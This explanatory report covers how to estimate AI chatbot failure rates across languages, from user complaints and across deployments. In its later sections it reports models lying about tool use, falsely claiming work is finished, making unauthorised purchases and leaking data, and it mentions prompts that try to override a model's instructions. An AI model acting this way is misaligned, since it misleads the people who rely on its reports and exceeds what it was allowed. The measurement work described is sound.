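Precision falls when errors are rarer, which weakens this method. GPT-4 deliberately inserted errors into the test answers, so they probably contained more errors than ordinary answers do, which would make the corrected rate too high.

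In five languages, people also marked errors in the test answers. The detector did much worse against their labels than against GPT-4's. In German, for example, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 89.5 to 65.0. The rates corrected using human labels still agreed fairly well with those corrected using GPT-4's, with a correlation of 0.83. But both sets of rates start from the same flagged tokens, so some of that agreement is automatic. The other 25 languages had no human labels.

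Averaged over 30 languages, the models hallucinated 7% to 12% of their tokens. The rate was lowest for Sindhi (5.8%), which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and highest for Hebrew (16.8%). It didn't correlate with a language's number of Wikipedia articles or its share of a large web archive.

Smaller models hallucinated more overall, although the larger of the two Gemma models had the higher rate. Models that officially support more languages also had higher rates, but that correlation comes from a handful of model families and is barely significant.

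Each language's questions came from its own Wikipedia, so the questions differed between languages. A small Wikipedia may mostly cover well-known subjects, which would make its questions easier and could hide a model's weakness in that language.

### Per claim and per reply

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that models write longer answers in languages they handle better. This means that two languages can have the same rate per claim but different rates per reply. Here is an example with invented figures, using the earlier formula for independent errors:

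| Language | Wrong claims | Claims per reply | Replies with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 12 | 11.4% |
| Swahili | 1% | 5 | 4.9% |

Each claim is equally reliable in English and Swahili, but counting errors per reply makes English look more than twice as bad. The Swahili speaker gets fewer errors partly because the model gives them less information.

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested five open models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic, and measured the share of answers with at least one hallucination. It found the opposite pattern, with consistently higher rates in the lower-resource languages. This was especially true of Icelandic, where up to 60% of the smallest model's answers contained a hallucination.

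The choice of unit can't explain why the two studies' results differ. If models wrote shorter answers in Icelandic and made errors at the same rate per token, fewer Icelandic answers would contain an error. So either the models were less accurate in Icelandic, or their answers weren't shorter, or the detector raised more false alarms there. False alarms are a real possibility because Thoresen and Smart also trained their detectors on synthetic errors.

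An earlier study, *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024), had models write biographies in 19 languages and compared the biographies with Wikipedia. It also found that hallucination rates varied, especially between high- and low-resource languages. Because the studies disagree, a team can't safely assume that a model's hallucination rate in a low-resource language will match its English rate or differ from it.

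### News answers in 14 languages

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion guide by the EBU and BBC.

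The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of answers misrepresented the news, "regardless of language or territory". This figure includes problems such as poor sourcing, so it isn't a hallucination rate. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content 45% of the Time* quotes the EBU's closer figure of 20% for answers with major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information.

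"Regardless of language" means that the problem appeared in every language, though the rates may have differed. If the answers were spread evenly, each language had about 215, and a 20% rate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The study could easily have missed a gap between 18% in one language and 23% in another. Different journalists also graded the answers in each language, and some may have been stricter than others. The EBU and its members were looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

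### Harmful requests

Government testing bodies from nine members of an international network, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK, ran the most detailed comparison of harmful output across languages. They translated English prompts, ran each one once, and had people in the participating institutes judge whether each reply was acceptable. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The work dates from around early 2025, and both models are now old.

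On average across the languages, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. These averages overstate the gap between English and the other languages for ordinary harmful requests, because about a third of the prompts tried to override the model's instructions, and outside English the models did worst on those prompts.

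The results for individual languages show how uneven the gap is:

- In Farsi, one annotator checked 496 replies to questions about privacy, intellectual property and non-violent crime. In 21 cases, the English reply was acceptable and the Farsi one wasn't. In six more, both were unacceptable. The Farsi failure rate was therefore at least 5.4%.
- In French, more than 90% of replies were acceptable on the two prompt sets that didn't involve attacks. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on private information, but that set had only 36 prompts, so the gap amounts to two or three replies per model.
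- In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category, so the choice of model can matter more than the language.

English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, the share of acceptable replies was lower in English than in the best-performing language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

Company tests of newer models show smaller differences. Anthropic sends its models direct harmful requests in several languages. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports similar rates of harmless replies across languages, with the lowest rate in English. Refusals of harmless requests varied more between languages. *Section 8*, an online summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 97.84% of replies were harmless, with minimal differences across seven languages.

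These scores are so close to 100% that they can differ only slightly between languages. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic made a harder version of the test with 140,000 prompts, but ran it only in English.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives one combined figure for Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, which doesn't show whether failure rates differ between them. Without standing instructions, 94.7% of replies were harmless, so 5.3% failed. If each language had the same number of prompts, the model could have failed 5.3% of the time in every language, or 4% of the time in six and 13% in the seventh. The figure doesn't cover Swahili, and Lemofouet and colleagues note that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than languages from other regions.

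### Graders that do worse in some languages

A difference in failure rates between languages can come from the grader as well as the model. In the joint exercise, a third model also judged every reply, and Vij and colleagues compared its labels with those of the human annotators. The labels differed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Swahili, they differed in no more than 5%. Disagreement therefore wasn't simply higher in languages with less training text, since Japanese has far more of it than Swahili.

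Some of these disagreements were probably about whether a reply counted as a refusal, not whether it was harmful. The French team reports that the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time.

The Japanese team published enough detail to calculate how many harmful replies the judge missed. These are the results for 400 prompts on privacy, intellectual property and crime:

| Model | Unacceptable, according to people | Unacceptable, according to the judge | Share of failures the judge caught |
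|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 (20.3%) | 41 (10.3%) | 51% |
| Model 2 | 30 (7.5%) | 11 (2.8%) | 37% |

The judge raised no false alarms here, but the failure rates based on its labels were only half and about a third of those based on the human annotators' labels. The annotators could see the judge's labels, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so its real performance could be worse.

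In Swahili, the judge also made the opposite mistake and marked some safe replies as unacceptable, including one that merely failed to answer a question about a hacked tax account. A team can't correct for both kinds of error with a single adjustment taken from English, so it needs human-labelled replies in each language.

Cultural associations can affect the judge too. It rejected a Farsi story about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, because the story "implicitly endorses the use of illegal weapons". It accepted an English version of the story in which the man is called Caleb.

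A team with a weak grader can translate replies into English and grade the translations. A 2025 study reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues found that this detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages. Another study in their review found that some harmful content changes meaning in translation, so a grader can miss it. For hallucination, *Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides a multilingual dataset for testing how well models detect errors. A team could use it to check its grader before relying on it.

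### Translated prompts

Translating one set of prompts into every language keeps the topics the same, but people don't write like translated prompts. The Farsi prompts were formal, for example, while native speakers might chat with a model in informal Farsi, which differs substantially. Many people also mix languages in one message.

Translation can change whether a request is harmful. The Cantonese annotator, who applied Canadian law, noted that the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt about copying it no longer tested anything. Translated prompt sets also miss harms that exist only where the target language is spoken. For example, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people.

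A model may not reply in the language of the prompt. One model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. Its score on Cantonese prompts is therefore weak evidence of how safe its Cantonese replies are, and a customer who reads only Cantonese may not understand its answers.

Writing separate questions in each language avoids these problems, but then the topics differ. Each question in Google's ECLeKTic dataset comes from a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of 12 languages when Google built the dataset. Translators or software then put the question into the other 11. To answer a translated question, the model has to transfer what it learned in one language to another. Anthropic used only the original-language questions for Opus 4.6 but the full set for Mythos Preview, and describes the full set as more challenging. Scores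 from the two system cards therefore aren't comparable.

*FactNet* (2026) compares hallucination rates across three tiers of languages, but it builds its questions from English labels. A gap between tiers could therefore come from obscure facts rather than from the model doing worse in the language.

### A pooled rate that hides a group

Suppose the refund company gets 90% of its traffic in English and 10% in Swahili. With invented figures, a million turns might look like this:

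| Language | Turns | Invented refund rules | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900,000 | 1,800 | 0.2% |
| Swahili | 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% |
| Pooled | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

The pooled failure rate is close to the English one, but the rate per turn is six times as high for Swahili speakers as for English speakers. If each customer asks 50 questions a year and failures are independent, about 10% of English speakers and 45% of Swahili speakers will get at least one invented rule a year. Using the pooled rate would give an estimate of 14% for everyone.

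A weak grader can hide much of this gap. If it catches 90% of the English failures but only 40% of the Swahili ones, and raises no false alarms, the measured rates will be 0.18% and 0.48%. The Swahili rate then looks less than three times as high as the English one, and the pooled rate falls to 0.21%.

Small samples are another problem. A random sample of 5,000 turns would contain about 500 in Swahili, including about six failures, which gives an interval for the Swahili failure rate of about 0.4% to 2.6%. If the team instead samples 2,500 turns in each language, it should find about 30 Swahili failures, and the interval narrows to about 0.8% to 1.7%.

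### Should each language have its own row?

Giving a language its own row for a failure makes sense when the rate is different enough to change the occurrence rating, or when the cause is different. Doing this for every language and every failure would make most worksheets unmanageable. An example of a different cause is a refund page that the company has translated into Swahili badly, or not at all. Someone has to translate it properly, and improving the English page won't help.

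Differences in a model's style between languages could also affect how often it fails. Anthropic found that Claude questions assumptions and corrects details more in English and Russian, and is warmer in Hindi and Arabic, according to The Decoder. If Claude is also less likely to challenge a Hindi speaker who asks about a refund rule that doesn't exist, it will make more errors of this kind in Hindi. The study describes Claude's style but doesn't measure those errors.

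A team that splits a row by language also has to choose the right denominator. Swahili failures are 0.12% of all traffic and English failures are 0.18%, so the Swahili row would look less urgent. These figures correctly measure how often the failure happens across the whole deployment, but they make the risk to any small group look low. To show the risk to Swahili speakers, the team should list the Swahili service separately and divide by Swahili turns, which gives 1.2%.

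A different detection rating may justify a separate row even when the failure rates are equal. Under the company's current control, staff read a sample of chats every week. If none of them reads Swahili, they won't catch any of the Swahili failures, and the detection rating for that row should be 10 instead of 8.

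## How many failures do user reports miss?

The refund company's staff read only a sample of chats, but customers read every reply to their own questions, in whatever language they use. Their complaints cost little to collect, and some teams have no other record of failures. But complaints will be far fewer than failures, because a customer has to notice a mistake and then bother to report it.

### From failures to complaints

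Let $E$ be the exposure (the number of turns), $F$ the failure rate, $d$ the share of failures that users notice, and $r$ the share of noticed failures that they report. The expected number of complaints is

$$C = E \times F \times d \times r \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = \frac{C}{E \times d \times r}$$

Suppose the company gets 12 complaints about invented refund rules in a million turns. If customers notice 20% of the invented rules and report 2% of those they notice, they report one failure in 250. Twelve complaints then imply about 3,000 failures, or 0.3% of turns.

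Both percentages are guesses. This is how the estimate changes if either one is off by a factor of three:

| | 0.67% reported | 2% reported | 6% reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% noticed | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% noticed | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 60% noticed | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

If both guesses are wrong in the same direction, the estimate can be nine times too high or too low. Chance adds much less error. The 95% interval around a count of 12 is about 6 to 21, so chance alone would put the failure rate between 0.16% and 0.52%.

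Without the guesses, complaints give only a minimum failure rate. Twelve confirmed failures in a million turns mean the rate is at least 0.0012%. Staff have to check each complaint, because a customer who is correctly told that a fare isn't refundable may complain too. If four of the 12 complaints are about correct answers, the estimate falls from 3,000 failures to 2,000.

Each type of failure needs its own values of $d$ and $r$. Suppose the chatbot produces 900 plausible false rules and 100 replies of gibberish. If customers notice 5% of the false rules and 90% of the gibberish, they notice 45 false rules and 90 gibberish replies. Even if they report the same share of each type they notice, two thirds of the complaints will be about gibberish, which makes up a tenth of the failures.

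### Who notices?

An invented refund rule looks just like a real one, so a customer usually needs another source to spot it. Some will find out only when the company refuses the refund, perhaps weeks after the chat.

Students describe the same problem in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), which sorted 87 of their comments about hallucination. One student received a detailed answer with dates and achievements, then checked online and found that some of it was wrong or made up. Another noticed that a summary of a scientific paper contained fake statistics because they weren't in the original. Nearly a quarter of the comments were about incorrect or nonexistent sources, which are easier to check than most claims.

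The way a chatbot writes can make people less likely to check its answers. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people were more likely to trust a more conversational chatbot, even when it gave them badly wrong information (McVerry, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 2026). Tools for verifying the answers made people more sceptical. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that even people whose task was to evaluate answers accepted wrong ones as credible when they were well formed.

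The company could estimate $d$ by showing customers test chats that contain an invented rule and counting how many object. The result would probably be too high, because people watch for errors more closely in a test. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found in an experiment with 419 people that a warning about hallucinations made people less likely to believe hallucinated text and more likely to click "dislike".

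### Failures that users like

Users sometimes give high ratings to conversations that may have harmed them. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall.

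The same was true of conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. This makes sense, because someone who still believes a false claim has no reason to give it a thumbs-down. But ratings were well below average where users had acted or made judgements against their own values, and in those conversations users often expressed regret.

The study shows that a low rate of thumbs-down ratings is poor evidence of safety. It doesn't show that people prefer the harmful part of a conversation, because the ratings apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better replies.

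Users may ask for harmful output deliberately. Someone who wants an abusive message and gets one is unlikely to report it, and the victim may never see the chat. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that, in the public chat collections WildChat and LMSYS, users' prompts were slightly more toxic where positive feedback followed. For failures like these, $r$ may be close to zero, in which case no realistic number of complaints would give a useful estimate.

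### Who reports?

Few people use rating buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers rated only about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), counting both thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

A model also classified the tone of the developers' follow-up messages, labeling about 7% of turns negative and about 1% positive. Developers clicked a rating button in only 32 of these positive or negative turns, or about 1% of them.

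This 1% is close to the 2% guessed in the refund example, but doesn't confirm it. The 1% includes praise as well as complaints, and developers can be annoyed by a correct answer. Clicking a button also takes less effort than writing to customer service, although a customer who has lost money has a stronger reason to write.

Follow-up messages such as "that's wrong" are a richer source of feedback than ratings, and a team can search its logs for them. In the public chats, later user messages often contained negative feedback. Nam and colleagues checked 50 messages that the model had labelled negative and agreed with 85% of the labels.

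However, the last reply in a conversation never gets a follow-up. Last replies made up roughly one in six replies in the Google logs, which had about 6,300 conversations. A customer who believes an invented refund rule may well thank the chatbot or leave. Satisfied users also leave without comment, which is why positive feedback makes up only 1.25% of user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). A team therefore can't treat silence as evidence that an answer was right.

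App reviews are even further removed from individual failures. Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, started with 3 million reviews of 90 apps with AI features. Keyword filters reduced these to about 20,000 that mentioned AI and used phrases such as "made up" or "makes no sense". A program ranked those reviews. Two researchers then read the top 1,000 and confirmed that 350 of them reported hallucinations.

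Massenon and colleagues divide 350 by 20,000 to get a prevalence of 1.75%. Nobody read 19,000 of the 20,000 reviews, so 1.75% is a minimum for the filtered set. It also isn't a failure rate, because one review can cover months of use and most users never write one.

Of the 350 reports, 38% were about incorrect facts, 25% about nonsensical or irrelevant output and 15% about fabricated information. Fabrication probably makes up a larger share of actual failures than of these reports, because invented details are often harder to notice than nonsense. The same caution applies to *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), in which 58% of the risks that chatbot users reported concerned validity and reliability.

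### Why not borrow a figure from medicine?

Drug regulators have a similar problem, because they rely partly on voluntary reports of side effects. Hazell and Shakir's review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), combined 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study used intensive data collection to find adverse reactions, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

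This may not apply to chatbots, but if users reported 6% of failures, twelve complaints would imply 200 failures in a million turns. That is a rate of 0.02%, one fifteenth of the earlier estimate. Using the 82% and 98% figures instead would give 67 and 600 failures.

Chatbot failures are probably reported less often than adverse drug reactions. A drug reaction often causes symptoms that a patient can feel and a doctor can examine, while a false answer may leave no sign that anything is wrong. Health professionals are also trained to look for reactions and have an official place to report them. A 2009 review, updated in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023), found that even their reporting depends strongly on knowledge and attitudes. Chatbot customers have different knowledge and attitudes,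 and often have no obvious place to complain.

The medical evidence undermines the assumption that people will report the failures that matter most. The median unreported share was still 85% for specific serious reactions to particular drugs, and 95% in five hospital-based studies of more serious or severe reactions.

### What complaints are good for

Complaints are an easy way to find failure modes that nobody had thought of. Students described a model that got stuck in a loop and couldn't get back to the right answer however they rephrased the question. App reviewers described a professional assistant that suddenly started using slang. As with red-team tests, one confirmed case is enough to add a worksheet row.

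Conversations that users have flagged also make useful test sets. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. It measured whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the error the user had flagged. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

OpenAI warns that these error rates, like those on its challenging prompts, don't represent production. Users selected these prompts by flagging errors, and they could flag only errors they noticed. A new model could therefore improve a lot on this test while making just as many of the errors that users miss.

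Complaints can also show whether a failure is becoming more common, as long as $d$ and $r$ stay the same, because both then cancel out when the company compares complaints per million turns in two periods. Counts this small are noisy, though. Even if nothing has changed, there is about a 7% chance of a difference at least as large as that between 12 complaints and 24, in either direction.

Publicity can change both $d$ and $r$. After a news story about a chatbot that invented a refund rule, more customers will check what they were told, and more will know that they can complain. The warning in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues also increased dislikes. A better feedback form could produce more complaints without any change in the model. *Feedback by Design* (2026) tested a chatbot interface meant to lower four barriers to giving feedback.

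Sorting complaints by the date of the chat, instead of the date of the complaint, helps show whether a wave of complaints came from news coverage or a model update. If a news story produces a wave of complaints about chats from months earlier, the failures aren't new. If the complaints are mostly about chats after a model update, the update is a more likely cause.

The people who give feedback can change too. Among the rated Claude conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. One possible explanation they give is that fewer people may rate conversations with basic mistakes as models improve, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the sample.

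### Registers of incidents and court cases

Some failures end up in public registers. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court cases involving material that AI invented, typically citations to cases that don't exist. Like the Air Canada ruling, these cases help a team rate severity but not occurrence, because nobody knows how many court filings people have written with AI.

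The numerator is also incomplete. A case enters the database only if a model invents a citation, the person filing it doesn't catch the mistake, a judge or opponent does, and the court's decision mentions it. The database therefore omits inventions that careful users catch before filing, whereas a customer who notices an invented refund rule can complain about it.

Suppose the number of new entries in the register doubles in a year while the number of filings written with AI triples. If courts catch the same share of invented citations as before, the rate per AI-written filing has fallen by a third, even though the register alone would make the problem look twice as bad. Earlier cases may also have led courts to check citations more often, in which case the rate has fallen further.

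### Estimating the missing reports from two channels

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This method is called capture-recapture. A company can try the same thing with two channels for complaints, such as a thumbs-down button and email. If $n_1$ failures appear in one channel, $n_2$ in the other and $m$ in both, the estimated total is

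$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose that over a year and 8 million turns, customers report 60 invented rules with the button and 40 by email, including eight reported both ways. The company then knows about 92 different failures. Customers emailed about eight of the 60 failures reported with the button, or 13%. If they emailed about the same share of all failures, there were 300 in total.

Eight matches are very few. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for bias in small samples, gives an estimate of 277, with a 95% interval of about 140 to 420.

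A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the two channels are independent, meaning that a failure reported with the button is as likely as any other to be reported by email. People who click feedback buttons are probably also more willing to write emails. If failures reported with the button are $k$ times as likely as the average failure to be reported by email, the formula gives about $N/k$ instead of the true total, $N$.

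The formula's estimate can be far too low. At a failure rate of 0.3%, 8 million turns would contain 24,000 invented rules, and customers who notice 20% of them would notice 4,800. Suppose 300 of those reached customers who are willing to complain, and the other 4,500 reached customers who never do. Sixty button reports and 40 emails from the willing group would overlap by about eight, as in the example. The formula would correctly estimate the 300 failures in that group but miss the other 4,500, along with the 19,200 that no customer noticed.

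Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Customers who click the button may feel that they have done their part and not write, which makes the overlap too small. Poor matching has the same effect. If staff recognise only four of the eight duplicates, the estimate doubles to 600.

Both channels should contain only confirmed failures. In the Google logs, about 200 turns had ratings, 2,900 had follow-ups with a positive or negative tone, and 32 had both. The formula gives about 18,000, or half of all turns. At best, that is an estimate of how many replies developers had an opinion about, including the good ones.

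Staff who review a random sample of the logs can find failures that no customer noticed, so the company can estimate the rate without capture-recapture. It can also use the sample to replace the guesses about $d$ and $r$. If 0.3% of the sampled turns are failures and customers send 12 complaints per million turns, customers are reporting about one failure in 250. Until the next review, the company can estimate the number of failures by multiplying new complaints by 250, unless the chatbot, the feedback form or the amount of publicity has changed.

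## Does a rate measured in one deployment hold in another?

A failure rate measured in one deployment is only sure to hold in another if the prompts, the model, its settings and the grading rule all stay the same, and in practice at least one of them usually changes. A company may therefore be using the wrong rate if it keeps its chatbot's old one after opening a new service, rewriting the instructions or moving to a newer model, or if it has no logs and borrows somebody else's.

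### A new mix of prompts

A change in what people ask is the easiest change to correct for, provided the team has a separate failure rate for each kind of prompt. If $w_c$ is the share of category $c$ in the new deployment and $F_c$ is the failure rate in that category, then

$$F_{\text{new}} = \sum_c w_c F_c$$

Suppose an assistant fails on 0.1% of coding questions and 2% of medical questions (the numbers are invented):

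| Deployment | Coding | Medical | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service for programmers | 95% | 5% | 0.195% |
| Service for clinics | 20% | 80% | 1.62% |

The assistant is exactly as reliable on each kind of question in both places, but the clinics' rate is about eight times as high.

This calculation assumes that the rate within each category stays the same, which often isn't true. The 2% might come from equal numbers of questions about doses, with a rate of 3.8%, and other medical questions, with a rate of 0.2%. If nine in ten of the clinics' medical questions are about doses, their medical rate is 3.44% and their overall rate is 2.8%. Narrower categories reduce this problem, but each one contains fewer examples.

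Small categories also make the new estimate much less certain than the old one. A sample of 10,000 turns from the programmers' service would contain 500 medical turns and about ten medical failures. The 95% interval for the medical rate is then about 1.0% to 3.6%, so the clinics' overall rate could be from 0.8% to 2.9%. If a category never came up in the old deployment, the team can't estimate its rate from the logs and has to test it separately.

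The team also needs to estimate the mix of requests before the new service has any traffic. Records from whatever the chatbot will replace, such as emails or phone calls, are a reasonable guide, although people may ask a chatbot things they wouldn't ask a person.

### The same model in a different product

Instructions can change a failure rate a lot for one model and hardly at all for another. OpenAI's workplace tests, which compared models with and without a policy on when to stop and ask the user, also give a rate for all misaligned outcomes together, from leaked data to unauthorised purchases:

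| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut the rate by more than half for the three older models but by only about an eighth for Astra. A team that expected the policy to cut Astra's rate by the same proportion as Sol's would have predicted a rate of about 1.4%, less than half the actual figure. The policy also narrowed the gap between the two models, from 5.5 times Astra's rate for Sol without it to 2.7 times with it.

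The tasks made mistakes more likely, so none of these rates applies to an ordinary office. But the policy's effect varied between models, so a team can't assume, without testing, that a control will help one model as much as it helped another.

OpenAI's products include standard instructions meant to prevent several kinds of deception, such as falsely reporting that work is finished. OpenAI leaves those instructions out when it tests for these behaviours. A company that builds on the model through the API writes its own instructions, so the model's rate of deception there could differ from both the test results and the rate in ChatGPT.

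A new model version can change many rates at once, raising some and lowering others. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 production rates that Williams and colleagues tracked changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Nobody could have predicted these changes from a general impression that the newer model was better.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues developed deployment simulation to forecast such changes before a release. It works in five steps:

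1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Freeze the grading instructions for every known kind. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
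5. After the release, grade real traffic in the same way and compare it with the forecast.

Because the method keeps the real mix of prompts, it needs no list of categories or weights. It simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't capture how users would react to the new model over several turns. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers made 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of the last three releases. They made the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing its production rates, and the other 40 were retrospective.

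The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Most other forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 turns. The last column shows what a team would have predicted by assuming nothing would change.

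| Category | Real rate | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Needless confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| Browser used as a calculator | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

The simulation predicted the rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it underestimated the rate of the browser trick by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

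### Was it better than assuming no change?

Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but overall it didn't. They scored each method by how probable it made the failure counts in real traffic. Simulation won in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Without the fabricated facts category, simulation would have had the better average.

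The high correlation is less impressive next to the baseline of assuming no change. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods, and the worst error from assuming no change is a factor of about five.

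Simulation is more useful when a rate is about to change a lot. It beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine steadier ones. It also correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common for 84% of the larger changes, which the no-change assumption can't predict at all. For smaller changes in harmful content, it got the direction right 8 times out of 14, which is close to chance. However, a team doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot.

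The history of these forecasts shows why such studies should publish their plans in advance. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The team therefore made the revised forecasts without knowing the outcome, but it didn't make all of them before the release. After looking at the results, it found two mistakes, the miscopied rate for fabricated facts and the faulty conversion from challenging prompts. Both had made the simulation look more accurate than it was.

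| Forecasts | Wins against no change | $p$ | Wins against challenging prompts | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Here $p$ is the probability of a result at least this favourable to simulation if simulation were no better than challenging prompts. In the April version, simulation looked clearly better. In the corrected version, the result is borderline, and Williams and colleagues say nobody should treat it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

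### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes once GPT-5.4 had traffic of its own:

- They had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulator, and compared the result with its real failure rate. The model and the prompts were the same, so any difference came from the environment.
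- They had GPT-5.4 answer GPT-5.2's conversations and then its own, both in the simulator. The model and the environment were the same, so any difference came from the prompts.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for the browser trick. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the live product's, which they have since fixed. Rates borrowed from another deployment can be wrong for the same reason, since two companies running the same model on the same questions can get different failure rates if their software differs.

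Prompt shift was small in this study partly because the deployments were alike. Each release replaced an earlier model in the same product only months later, and the users were largely of the same kind. Williams and colleagues caution that the results aren't evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. OpenAI also lists new tools, major product changes, world events and the time of year as reasons old conversations may stop resembling new ones.

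Rates also drift from week to week even when the model's name stays the same, although the largest changes in the study came with new models. Because of this drift, Williams and colleagues think a simulation should probably use the most recent conversations available rather than sampling from the whole period, as theirs did.

The refund company could run a small version of this before it changes models. It should replay the same chats with the old model too, since it already knows that model's live failure rate. Suppose the old model invents a refund rule in 0.3% of live turns but in only 0.2% of 50,000 replayed ones. The replay is missing about a third of the failures, perhaps because it supplies today's refund page instead of the one that was online at the time. The new model's replayed rate is probably too low as well. Multiplying it by 1.5 would correct it only roughly, because the flaw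 may affect the two models differently.

### Replaying agents

Replay is harder for agents because their tools act on other systems. If the refund chatbot can pay out money, a replay that reaches the live system will issue real refunds. Cutting the chatbot off from its tools prevents this, but then the replay no longer tests the product.

Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff for which they could recover the code as it was at the time. They gave the simulating model the original session, the old code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. A judge then saw pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had all the extra material, which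 is about what guessing would produce.

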